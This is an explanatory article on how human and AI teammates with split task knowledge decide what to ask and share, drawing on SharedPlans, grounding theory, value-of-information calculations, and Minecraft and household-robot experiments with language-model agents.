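# What to Ask and What to Share When Human and AI Teammates Each Lack Part of the Task Knowledge

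## What it means for teammates to lack task knowledge

A team member has incomplete domain knowledge when they lack some of the facts, rules or goals that a joint task depends on. For example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner together. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make a lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Kate knows what goes into her mushroom puffs and Dan knows what goes into his lasagna, but neither knows the other's recipe, there is only one lasagna pan, and nobody has picked a dessert. They can ask each other questions, share information (volunteer something nobody requested), look things up, or carry on cooking without the missing knowledge. Psychologists have studied this problem in human teams, and computer scientists have studied it because they want to build machines that could take Kate's or Dan's place.

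Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, used two cooks, Kate and Dan, making dinner together to explain SharedPlans, a formal model of what team members must believe and intend before the team has a plan. Both cooks must believe that dinner will consist of particular dishes made by particular people, and that the other believes this too. Both must also intend that dinner get made and that the other succeed. Each dish then needs its own plan, which may still be partial. Neither cook has to know everything. Kate has to know a recipe for the puffs, but Dan only has to believe that she has one, that it will work, and that she thinks it will. The model has no separate rule that agents must communicate, since communication and help both follow from the intention that the partner succeed. For example, if Dan is chopping onions for his sauce, he will consider chopping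 an extra one for Kate if that reduces his own overall effort in getting dinner made.

If a robot takes Dan's place, the pair becomes a human-AI team. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by a US expert committee writing mainly about military systems, defines such a team as at least one person and at least one AI system that have to collaborate and coordinate to get a task done. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that talk of AI teammates may mislead users, and he prefers terms like "supertools" that leave the human plainly in control. The committee kept the word "team" because teammates depend on each other in a way that a soldier and a helmet do not. That dependence is what matters for working out who should tell whom what. The committee added that teammates need not be equal in ability or authority.

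### Facts, rules, goals and unnoticed gaps

Some gaps are missing facts, such as whether there are enough mushrooms or whether the pan is free at six. A cook who lacks such a fact usually knows what to ask, and can often find the answer without the partner, for example by looking in the fridge.

Other gaps concern rules or actions, meaning how to do the task at all. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having a recipe. In another of Grosz and Kraus's examples, she buys an unassembled bicycle and knows only that the instructions are in the box. Under the model, she can still have a partial plan, provided she believes that she can find a full recipe and carry it out. But this gap is more serious than a missing fact, because until Kate reads the instructions she cannot judge whether she can do each step.

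Goals and preferences are a different kind of missing knowledge because they are in another person's head. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent to book a flight to London without stating a budget, a preferred departure time or how much they mind a layover. Neither searching airline sites nor using a more capable model will supply these details. The agent can guess them from earlier bookings, sometimes well, but only the traveller can confirm the guess.

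An agent is in the worst position when it does not know that it lacks some of the task knowledge. Suppose Kate plans to use all the mushrooms in the house, and Dan needs some for his lasagna. Kate has never seen his recipe, so she has no reason to notice a conflict, even though she sincerely intends that Dan's dish succeed. Grosz and Kraus concede that agents built to their definitions can fail in this way. They see only two ways to be sure of catching every conflict. Kate could work out every way Dan might make his dish and avoid clashing with any of them, which would leave her with hardly any options. Or the two could keep each other informed of every detail of their plans, which would take an enormous amount of communication. Grosz and Kraus consider neither practical and leave the compromise to the designer, who should build in more advance knowledge where an unforeseen conflict would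 do more harm.

The mushroom case is also awkward because neither cook knows that there are too few mushrooms for both dishes. That is the relevant fact, meaning the one that changes which decision is best. Dan knows that lasagna takes mushrooms and Kate knows that the puffs will use them all, but what each cook knows seems to them to matter only for one recipe.

### Who knows and who does not

For any single piece of task knowledge, two partners can stand in four positions.

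| | The partner knows it | The partner does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent knows it** | No message | Share |
| **The agent does not know it** | Ask | Search together |

Formal work most easily leaves out the case where teammates must search together for knowledge that neither has. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines each agent's gap as the complete plan minus the part that agent holds. It then assumes that the two agents' parts add up to the complete plan, which guarantees that the pair can solve the task by talking but also means that they never both lack the same part. Kate and Dan with the bicycle have no such guarantee. In the SharedPlans model, they need a full plan for finding a recipe before they have the recipe itself, so they must agree on how to look for it.

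A teammate needs to share a fact their partner lacks only when it is relevant to something the partner is going to decide. For example, Kate knows how to make mushroom puffs and Dan does not, but she has no reason to teach him while she is the one making them.

The larger difficulty is that an agent cannot tell from the table alone which cell it is in. Kate has a fair idea of her row, except where she has gaps she hasn't noticed. The column depends on what Dan knows, so she needs a partner model, an estimate of what he knows, believes and intends (psychologists call the ability to form one "theory of mind"). If she wrongly assumes he knows a fact, she won't share it when she should.

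Sending no message is therefore safe only if both partners know the thing and know that they share it. This shared knowledge is their common ground, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people build it. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan's question became part of the common ground only once Barbara had shown that she understood it. People keep going until both believe that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. How much evidence of understanding people need depends on the stakes. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, imagines Don arranging to meet Michael at a restaurant. Don needs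 less evidence that Michael got the message if Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters whether Michael is punctual.

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, apply the idea to present-day AI agents. They list twelve challenges: five concern what an agent must convey to its user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four apply to all of their communication. One of those four is verification, because a user who has stated a goal still needs some way to check that the agent registered it. Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean only practical alignment about the state of the task, without suggesting that an agent understands things as a person does.

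### What a question is worth

The table says when a question is possible. It does not say when one is worth asking, and for that there is a standard tool from decision theory, the value of information, which Dong and colleagues trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. Write b for an agent's belief, meaning the probability b(θ) that it gives to each way θ that things might be. Write U(θ, a) for the payoff of action a if θ is the truth. The value of acting now is the best expected payoff available under that belief:

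V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Now let the agent put a question q. Each possible answer y has some probability p(y | q, b) and would change the belief to b_y. The value of the question is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent should ask if VoI(q) is greater than c, the time, effort or interruption that the exchange imposes. A language model can estimate these quantities by simulating the user's likely replies. If no possible answer would change what the agent does, VoI(q) is zero.

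Suppose Dan now realizes that both dishes need mushrooms, and he thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Kate will leave him enough. He can make the lasagna or fall back on spaghetti. The lasagna is worth 10 if there are enough mushrooms. If there are not, dinner is ruined and the lasagna is worth −20. Spaghetti is worth 4 either way. Now suppose instead that a lasagna without enough mushrooms is merely pointless and worth 0, with the other values unchanged.

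| | Failure pays −20 | Failure pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasagna, without asking | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Spaghetti, without asking | 4 | 4 |
| V(b), the better of the two | 4 | 7 |
| Expected value after Kate's answer | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 |
| Value of the question | 8.2 − 4 = 4.2 | 8.2 − 7 = 1.2 |

If asking carries a penalty of 2, Dan should ask when failure would be ruinous but not when it would be harmless. His uncertainty is the same in both columns, and Kate's answer would reduce it by the same amount (about 0.88 bits). A rule that tells Dan to ask whenever his confidence drops below a fixed level therefore cannot get both cases right. With a threshold of 0.8 he asks in both, and with a threshold of 0.6 he asks in neither. This is Dong and colleagues' main objection to rules based on confidence or information gain alone.

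The effort of communicating deserves as much care as the benefit, and Dan is not the only one who bears it. Clark and Brennan describe eleven kinds of effort, which they call costs. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, the addressee has to receive and understand it, and both bear the remaining seven costs, including those of delays and mistakes. In their account, people try to keep the total effort down, not just their own share, a principle they call least collaborative effort. An assistant that can generate questions with almost no effort should still consider its user's time.

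*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same kind of reasoning to office software. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the user didn't start it with a click, LookOut chose between staying quiet, asking, and drafting an appointment. Asking usually does less harm than opening a calendar for somebody who doesn't want an appointment, but it is usually a bit worse than opening one for somebody who does. From these comparisons Horvitz derived two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the payoffs, so the program needs a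 higher probability to act when the user is deep in other work and an unwanted calendar is more of a nuisance. When LookOut could not work out which day an email meant, it acted less precisely and displayed the whole week.

Dan's dinner has thresholds too. If asking lowers his payoff by 2 and a failed lasagna is worth −20, he should ask whenever his probability that there are enough mushrooms is between about 0.33 and 0.92. If a failed lasagna is worth 0, he should ask only between about 0.33 and 0.5. His actual probability is 0.7, so he should ask in the first case and make the lasagna without asking in the second.

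### What telling is worth

In the harmless-failure case, Kate knows how many mushrooms she will use. Dan is about to make lasagna and won't ask her, because the question is worth only 1.2 to him. If the mushrooms will run out, telling him is worth 4, because he switches from lasagna, with a payoff of 0, to spaghetti, with a payoff of 4. If there will be enough, telling him is worth 0 because he makes lasagna anyway. Averaged over Dan's own probabilities, telling him is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, the same as the question.

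A fact that is not worth asking for can still be worth sharing. If a message from Kate also reduces the pair's gain by 2, she should send one when the mushrooms will run out and otherwise say nothing. Dan would have to ask every evening to get news that helps him on three evenings in ten, while Kate would send a message only on those three. Her volunteering the news gains the pair 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 0.6 on average, whereas his asking would lose them 0.8.

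All of this depends on Kate knowing what Dan would do without her message. When failure is ruinous, he would make spaghetti, so telling him there are enough mushrooms is worth 6 and telling him there are not is worth nothing. His choice also depends on his belief, since even with a harmless failure he would make spaghetti if he put the probability at 0.3 instead of 0.7. If Kate wrongly thinks he has given up on the lasagna, she will see no point in mentioning the shortage, and he will carry on and lose 4. Kate has the answer but has to guess Dan's belief. A teammate deciding what to ask doesn't have that problem, because it knows its own belief and is missing the answer instead.

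Dan could take Kate's silence as good news if he were sure that she knows he needs mushrooms, knows which dish he is making and would speak up about a shortage. Otherwise, her silence may only mean that she never thought about the mushrooms. Clark and Brennan find a similar caution in ordinary conversation, where people look for positive signs that the other person has understood and don't settle for the absence of complaints.

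Sharing can also reveal a conflict that neither teammate has noticed. The formula for the value of a question compares only questions the agent has already thought of, and in the original mushroom case, neither cook had noticed the conflict, so neither would have thought to ask about mushrooms. Kate could still have mentioned that she was about to use all the mushrooms, but she would have needed some idea of what goes into Dan's lasagna to see a reason to.

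## Two Minecraft players who each hold part of the plan

Before Kate can decide what to tell Dan, she needs to estimate what he does not know. In 2023, Bara and colleagues set out to have a machine estimate the gaps in both its partner's knowledge and its own, a task they called collaborative plan acquisition. In most earlier research on plan recognition, the machine only observed someone's actions and inferred their plan. Bara and colleagues presented their problem as new because both partners start with incomplete plans and can talk while they work.

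The setting was a game that Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) had built inside Minecraft and described in *MindCraft*. Two players have to make a particular block, such as an emerald block. They can get basic blocks by hitting a source, and they can stack two blocks to make a new kind. The recipes differ from those in ordinary Minecraft. In one game, iron and yellow wool make cobblestone. Each player gets an incomplete recipe chart and a few tools that work only on certain blocks, so a player may know a recipe but be unable to move the ingredients. Each player sees the world from their own viewpoint, and the two talk only by text chat.

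In one game, a player noticed that her chart had no recipe for soul sand, which the emerald block required, and asked her partner about it. He replied that he didn't know how to make black wool, one of the ingredients of soul sand. They swapped recipes and soon finished. In another game, a player mentioned that the pair needed cyan wool, unsure whether his partner knew this. She knew, but her chart did not show how to make it, so she asked. He gave her the recipe and added that one of the two ingredients was ready.

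### The plan as a graph

Bara and colleagues write the complete plan as a directed AND-graph, P = (V, E). Each node in V is a sub-goal, here a block to make, and each edge in E points from an ingredient to the block that needs it. The "AND" means that players need all of a block's ingredients to make it.

Both players see every node but only some of the arrows. Player i starts with the partial plan P_i = (V, E_i), where E_i is a subset of E, and lacks the arrows in E \ E_i. Suppose blocks d and e combine to make c. A player who lacks the arrows d → c and e → c can see that all three blocks are in the plan, but not that d and e make c.

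An agent in player i's position has two tasks. O is the video it has seen so far, and D is the chat so far.

- **Its own gap.** For every possible arrow that it does not hold, the agent estimates the probability that the arrow belongs to the complete plan: P(e ∈ E \ E_i | O, D), for each e in V² \ E_i. V² is the set of all possible links between nodes.
- **Its partner's gap.** For every arrow that it does hold, the agent estimates the probability that partner j lacks it: P(e ∈ E \ E_j | O, D), for each e in E_i.

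An agent that solved the first task would have the whole plan without asking anyone. If it solved the second, it would know which of its recipes were worth sharing.

### What the models learned from

Bara and colleagues added 60 new games to the 100 from 2021, all played between two people. The original 100 games averaged a little over seven minutes and about 20 chat exchanges. Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered questions about what the pair had already made, who knew how to make what, and what each was making at that moment. The questions were paired, so if one player had to say whether she could make yellow wool, the other had to say whether he thought she could.

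The answers show that people form a partner model slowly. When asked what one of them was making, the two players gave matching answers about 12% of the time at the start of a game and more than 60% of the time by the end. In a pilot of 32 games, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai also varied whether the players had the same recipes and tools. Pairs with the same recipes and tools averaged 10 exchanges a game, compared with 15 when only the recipes differed, 22 when only the tools differed and 28 when both did.

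For the 2023 study, seven annotators labelled each chat message with its purpose, or dialogue move. The 35 labels include asking about a recipe, stating a recipe, admitting to not knowing how to make something, and telling the partner to make a block. Many labels also record which block or tool the message concerns. The annotators' agreement on a portion that all seven labelled was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

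Bara and colleagues then trained a model in three stages. Every stage took in the chat, the video and the player's own partial plan.

1. The first stage learned to predict the partner's dialogue moves.
2. The second used what the first had learned to predict the partner's state of mind: what the partner was trying to make, what they believed was finished, and whether they knew how to make a given block.
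3. The third used the output of both earlier stages to predict the missing arrows, first the agent's own and then the partner's.

A baseline model skipped the first two stages and went straight from chat, video and plan to the missing arrows.

The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged arrows that are missing, and recall, the share of missing arrows that the model flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model that flags every arrow scores well only if most of them are missing.

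In the second stage, dialogue moves raised the best F1 for judging whether the partner knew a recipe from 49 to 58 out of 100, about the same as the players' own score. They raised the best F1 for guessing what the partner was trying to make from 7 to 15, while the players scored 46.

### The scores for the two gaps

The models had much higher F1 scores on the partner's gaps than on their own, counted over all arrows at the end of a session.

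| Added to the baseline | Own missing arrows | Partner's missing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.0 | 71.3 |
| Dialogue moves | 16.7 | 71.4 |
| Partner's intention | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| Intention and dialogue moves | 19.8 | 75.0 |
| Dialogue moves and all three mental states | 17.4 | 73.5 |

The extra stages helped slightly. Most of the gain came from adding the partner's intention, even though the second stage predicted it poorly. Dialogue moves added almost nothing on their own, but they probably contributed to that gain, since the intention model was built on them. Adding every available input gave lower scores than adding intention alone.

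Bara and colleagues counted how often a model changed its verdict on whether the partner lacked a given arrow, and added up how much its confidence changed. The models that took account of the partner's intentions and messages changed less than the baseline throughout the session, and all of the models became more accurate as the session went on. Stability matters if an agent will use these verdicts to decide when to interrupt someone, because verdicts that keep changing are a poor guide.

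From these results, Bara and colleagues concluded that a machine teammate should work out what knowledge its partner is probably missing and share it, and ask the partner for whatever it is missing itself. They thought common ground would improve if both partners did this. They did not build an agent that followed this advice, but a later experiment with a household robot tested whether predicting a partner's actions helps.

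### Is a partner's gap really easier to predict?

The advice may well be right, but the gap between 20 and 75 is weak evidence for it because the first task requires searching all possible links, while the second requires searching only the arrows the agent already has.

Suppose a plan has 8 nodes and 10 arrows, and each player knows 7 of the arrows. There are 8 × 7 = 56 possible arrows between the nodes, so the agent's 3 missing arrows are among the 49 it doesn't already know. The second task has only 7 candidates, the arrows the agent knows. Its partner must lack 3 of these, because the two players together hold all 10.

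Now consider a "model" that ignores the chat and the video and labels every candidate as missing.

| | Own gap | Partner's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 49 | 7 |
| Actually missing | 3 | 3 |
| Precision if it flags everything | 3/49 = 0.06 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Recall if it flags everything | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

This baseline scores five times as high on the partner's gap without any knowledge of either player. The published tables have no such baseline, so it's hard to tell how much of the 71 to 75 reflects an understanding of the partner.

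A model equally skilled at both tasks could produce scores like the published ones. For example, a model that flags 99% of the missing arrows and wrongly flags 52% of the others on both tasks would score about 0.20 on its own gap and 0.74 on its partner's. The real plans varied in size and the real models may have behaved quite differently, so this doesn't show that the two tasks were equally hard, only that we can't tell from the scores whether they were. Bara and colleagues blamed the low scores on the large number of possible links.

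The two tasks also call for different kinds of knowledge. In the first, the agent has to guess the content of a recipe it has never seen. In the second, it has the recipe and only has to judge whether its partner has it too. A player can ask for a recipe without being able to guess it, and the player who asked about soul sand only had to notice that her chart showed no way to make it. A low score on the first task means that the model could not supply the answer, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could have found the right question. Gaps in a MindCraft player's chart are visible, whereas Kate had nothing comparable to alert her to the mushroom shortage.

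Another difficulty is that Bara and colleagues define the partner's gap as what the partner lacked at the start, so an arrow still counts as missing after the partner has learned it. Predicting this is reasonable if the aim is to reconstruct who began with what, but a teammate five minutes into a game needs to know what the partner lacks now. Otherwise it will keep explaining things it has already explained.

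The gains from modeling the partner's intention are still valid, because they compare models on the same task with the same candidates. The practical advice is also sound, but for a simpler reason than the F1 scores. An agent choosing what to share has a short list of options, while an agent missing a recipe has a long list of possible guesses, so it should ask for the recipe. The F1 scores don't show that machines are better at recognizing a partner's ignorance than their own.

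An agent may be able to infer what it doesn't know when there are few possibilities. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this with a simulated person who wants a gem somewhere on a small grid of locked doors. In one scenario, the person walks up to a red door and says "Can you get the red key?" The agent has to infer which gem the person wants, notice that a yellow door also blocks the way, and bring both keys. With seven worked examples in their instructions, the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants. The knowledge gap in this test is one-sided, since only the agent doesn't know the goal.

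The 2023 study has other limits, most of which Bara and colleagues acknowledge. Each game had a single correct plan, so a model never had to decide whether a partner's unfamiliar method would work just as well. Both players wanted the same thing. All the conversations were between people, and a person working with a machine would probably have to confirm, repeat and correct more. The researchers compared models' predictions with an answer key but never had a model play, so they could not tell whether a partner would have welcomed the information or made the block sooner.

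### Language-model agents with split knowledge

The scores are also out of date. The 2023 models used BERT, a 2018 language model, to process the chat, and were trained on only 160 games. A present-day language model should have little trouble extracting a recipe from a chat message. Later researchers have therefore mostly asked whether language-model agents exchange the right information when they play.

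White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating Action by Action*, also studied Minecraft agents with missing recipes. In one version of their cooking task, an agent might have to bake a cake while holding only the recipe for a baked potato, so it had to get the cake recipe from a teammate. In the full-information control, agents did the same tasks with every recipe visible. Hiding the recipes lowered performance by about 15% for the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some agents never asked for the recipe. Others received it but failed to carry it out, a problem that better questions would not fix.

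An agent can use a prompt instead of a trained model to reason about its partner. *MindForge* (2024) instructs a Minecraft agent to take the other agent's perspective and describe what that agent knows and probably needs. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) makes telling and asking explicit choices by giving each agent's output separate places for facts to broadcast and information to request. In one of its tasks, an agent that can read files but not change them has to tell a partner with the opposite permissions where everything is.

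Agents that communicate well individually can still fail as a team. *CRAFT* (2026) shows this in a task where several agents each see a different side of a block structure and instruct a builder. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) uses the same task and also reports that language models struggle to communicate cooperatively when each holds private information.

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2023 study, and four of that study's five authors worked on it. In its task, two agents sorted objects into bins on a table. Each agent held some of the clues, such as that two objects belong in the same row, and could reach only part of the table. Neither knew which clues the other had. Moving an object, sharing a clue and asking a question each used up a turn, so an agent that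 sent a message could not move an object that turn.

Peng and colleagues trained small open models under four sets of rules. In the "ask only" games, agents could share a clue only in reply to a question. The researchers also tested a checker that rejected moves that broke the rules, repeated earlier messages or contradicted what the agent could deduce. They then had 30 people play 360 games with the agents, with the checker switched on. The table gives the success rate for the best version of Llama 3.1 under each set of rules.

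| What the agents could do | Two agents | Two agents with checker | Agent and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and share | 59% | 89% | 92% |
| Ask only | 57% | 83% | 88% |
| Share only | 37% | 65% | 78% |
| Neither | 85% | 94% | 91% |

Among the agents that could communicate, those that could only share did worst. Without the checker, 79% of their clues were redundant. When agents could both ask and share, 60% of the clues were still redundant. Only 13% to 15% of questions concerned an object the asker already knew about. This is a fairer comparison than the F1 scores because both figures count wasted messages in the same game, and it gives the opposite result. These agents were better at telling what they themselves lacked than what their partner lacked. Peng and colleagues suggest that useful sharing is harder to learn because the agent has to infer what its partner already knows, which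 is the difficulty Kate had with Dan.

The silent agents' success is weak evidence against communicating, because they succeeded largely by trying placements until one worked. Peng and colleagues also think that the Llama models had memorized common patterns of moves. Another model, Qwen, scored only 35% in silence without the checker. Guessing does little harm in this game because a wrong placement only wastes a turn. It would be a worse policy in a task like cooking, where a failed attempt can ruin the meal.

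Games with the silent agent took about as many steps as games with the agent that could ask and share, but the silent agent made more rejected placements, 3.6 a game compared with 1.9. Players also found its behavior more confusing, and they tried to talk to it about three times a game even though it never replied.

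## A household robot that can observe, share or predict

An agent that cannot talk to its partner can still watch what the partner is doing, learn what the partner knows about the world, or predict what the partner will do next. Researchers often treat all three as knowing one's partner. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately with pairs of language-model agents doing housework in a simulator. Watching the partner and exchanging knowledge mostly helped, but having to predict the partner's next action nearly always made the pair less successful.

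### The housework and the two agents

The tasks came from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks for a person and a robot in 60 simulated houses. In some tasks, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, either agent can do any part in any order. Others require a certain arrangement (putting books next to each other on a shelf) or order (taking candles off the table before bringing the plates). Others include something the robot can't do, such as washing dishes.

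In the 2026 experiment, one copy of a language model controlled the robot and another controlled a simulated human. The robot could move around, open and close furniture, and carry objects. The human could also clean, fill, pour, and switch things on and off. Both knew the rooms and furniture from the start but had to find the objects. At each decision, an agent read a text summary of the objects it knew about, wrote brief reasoning, and chose an action, such as exploring the kitchen. The agents did not send each other messages.

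In the original benchmark, the robot also received everything the human saw. Szlatincsán and colleagues removed this advantage, so each agent recorded only what was in its own field of view. These records can go out of date, for example when the human moves a plate while the robot is in another room.

Even with the advantage, agents had trouble coordinating. Chang and colleagues found that two separately controlled agents averaged 3,295 simulator steps per task, compared with 2,519 for one agent working alone.

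### Three kinds of partner information

Szlatincsán and colleagues could switch each of these on or off:

- **Observation.** While the two agents were in the same room, each received a description of what the other was visibly doing, such as walking or picking up an apple. Each also added to its own record whatever the other could see at that moment.
- **Knowledge exchange.** When the agents were in the same room, their object records merged, so both had the latest known position of everything that either had found. The merged record did not include plans, or any label showing which agent had found or moved an object.
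- **Prediction.** Before choosing its own action, each agent had to write down the action it expected its partner to take next.

Turning each of the three switches on or off gives eight versions. The researchers ran each version on the same 1,000 tasks with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. A task counted as a success only if the agents met all of its conditions. Wasted effort is the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily. These are the results without prediction.

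| | Neither | Observation | Exchange | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, Llama 8B | 60.9% | 58.8% | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Success, Llama 70B | 76.0% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.5% |
| Success, Gemini | 80.4% | 81.2% | 79.9% | 81.1% |
| Success, DeepSeek | 82.3% | 83.6% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Steps, Llama 8B | 4,214 | 4,022 | 4,914 | 3,781 |
| Steps, Llama 70B | 3,056 | 3,425 | 3,041 | 3,095 |
| Steps, Gemini | 4,118 | 3,193 | 3,081 | 2,911 |
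| Steps, DeepSeek | 3,857 | 3,112 | 2,951 | 2,794 |
| Wasted effort, Llama 8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 69.6% | 58.5% |
| Wasted effort, Llama 70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 43.0% | 36.5% |
| Wasted effort, Gemini | 44.3% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Wasted effort, DeepSeek | 38.2% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 27.5% |

Observation reduced wasted effort for all four models, by about 10 points for DeepSeek and 11 for Gemini. An agent that sees its partner carrying a plate doesn't need to fetch the same one. Exchange mainly saved time, because an agent didn't have to search for objects its partner had already found. It cut steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, with almost no change in success. For these two models, observation or exchange alone saved nearly as much time as both together. Each version had a single run, so success rates that differ by a point or two are effectively equal.

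The two Llama models also did the tasks with full information, so both agents always knew where every object was. Steps fell by 43%, but wasted effort fell only from 62.3% to 60.0% for the smaller model and from 39.4% to 35.6% for the larger. Most of the duplicated work therefore had little to do with missing facts about the house, since two agents can both go to get a plate even when each knows where it is.

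### Why exchange hurt the smallest model

Llama 8B did worst with exchange but no observation. Success fell by 6.6 points, about three times the standard error of such a difference, and the agents took longer and wasted more effort.

Szlatincsán and colleagues think the model couldn't tell who had changed the environment. Suppose the robot remembers a cup in the kitchen, but after it meets the human in the hallway, its record puts the cup on the dining table. Since nobody else is in the house, a careful reasoner could work out that the human had moved the cup and that this part of the task might be finished. A weaker reasoner may miss this and move the cup again. Newly listed objects cause a similar problem, because both agents now know about them but neither knows whether the other is about to pick them up.

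Adding observation raised success to 62.3%, the model's best result in this setting, which fits the explanation. Llama 70B also wasted more effort with exchange alone, though its success rate did not fall. But the researchers did not test the explanation directly, and the full-information condition complicates it. Objects also moved in that condition without a label showing who had moved them, yet Llama 8B succeeded in 64.7% of tasks. One difference is that it received information continuously, whereas exchange delivered many changes at once when the agents met. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest labelling each shared fact with its source. This would be a simple fix, and comparing labelled with unlabelled facts would also test their explanation.

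### Why prediction lowered success

The next table shows how many percentage points prediction added to or took from the success rate.

| | Neither | Observation | Exchange | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −5.9 | −2.2 | +1.9 | −5.1 |
| Llama 70B | −3.1 | −3.7 | −4.8 | −4.7 |
| Gemini | −4.4 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek | −7.1 | −5.2 | −6.6 | −2.4 |

Success fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce 15 drops out of 16. Success rose only for Llama 8B with exchange alone, and that gain was within the margin of error. Having to reason about the partner may have partly made up for not seeing it.

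Most predictions of the partner's next action were wrong. Agents rarely make decisions at the same moment, so when one makes a prediction, the other is usually in the middle of an action. The researchers therefore scored the predictions in two ways. The best model got the type of action right about 55% of the time when either the partner's current action or its next one counted as correct, but its best score was 35% when only the next action counted. Much of the apparent success at prediction came from recognizing what the partner was already doing. Even in the full-information condition, the best score for the next action was 46%.

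Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents committed too early. A robot that expects the human to fetch a plate leaves the plate alone, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches it. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that the agents were deferring to each other too often, rather than getting in each other's way. DeepSeek's results fit this account, since its losses shrank as its predictions became more accurate, but the Llama models did not show this pattern.

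Unlike an answer to a question, a prediction also gives the agent no new information. It can help only by improving the agent's reasoning, and asking for a single action may make that reasoning worse by hiding the agent's uncertainty. If the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the human will fetch the plate and considers every other action less likely, it will write down "fetch the plate", although the human will probably do something else.

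Some of the loss may come from how the researchers asked for predictions. The instructions were longer and listed the partner's possible actions. The limit on how much an agent could write at each decision stayed the same, so thinking about the partner left less room for planning. The instruction did get agents to think about their partners more, as they mentioned them in 55% to 100% of decisions, up from 10% to 53%, but they still did worse.

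### What the robot experiment leaves open about partner models

These agents predicted each other's actions, whereas the Minecraft models predicted what knowledge a partner lacked, which helps an agent decide what to share. The robot and the simulated human didn't have to decide, because they exchanged everything automatically. The exchange was also instant and had no penalty, so it shows the most that sharing object locations could achieve. The results are evidence against making agents guess each other's next action, but not against partner models in general. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), agents on other household tasks estimated each other's beliefs to decide when and what to communicate. This reduced communication by 64% to 79% and improved efficiency by 4% to 28% compared with earlier methods.

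Letting the agents talk might not have helped. In *LLawCo*, Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026) added messages to the PARTNR tasks. Silent Llama 8B agents succeeded in 62% of tasks, but only 49% to 52% when they talked using three existing methods. For Llama 70B, success fell from 73% to between 65% and 70%. Zhou and colleagues then had each model derive a few rules for cooperating from its own failures, and trained it on successful games that followed those rules. After training, the talking agents beat the silent ones with three of four models, though only one gain was large, from 64% to 74% for Qwen 3 14B. The silent agents had no such training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of talking.

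A language model also played the human in the 2026 robot experiment. When Chang and colleagues paired real people with a robot run by Llama 70B, the pairs succeeded in 91% of tasks because the people adapted to the robot's mistakes. But they took 4,268 steps, compared with 3,047 for a person working alone and 2,370 for two people. A poor robot may therefore reduce the success rate less with a real person than with a simulated one, but the real person would spend extra time making up for its mistakes.

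All four models are small or no longer recent, and a stronger model might predict better. But DeepSeek, which had the highest success rate of the four, lost the most from prediction when it could neither observe nor exchange information, so the penalty did not simply shrink as models improved.

### Matching how deeply partners reason

Prediction worked much better in Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, provided the two agents reasoned to suitable depths. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, predicts the partner's action and responds to it. A depth-2 agent assumes its partner is at depth 1. In general, a depth-k agent predicts the action b that a depth-(k − 1) partner would choose in situation s, then picks the action a that maximizes Q(s, b, a), the value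 to the pair of taking those two actions in that situation.

The simplest test was a game in which two agents each choose A or B at the same time and score 5 points only if they choose differently. They play 15 rounds, starting from a failure. Suppose both have just chosen A. A depth-0 agent sees its partner's A and switches to B, so two depth-0 agents both switch and fail again. Two depth-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A and fail. A depth-0 agent and a depth-1 agent succeed because only the depth-0 agent switches.

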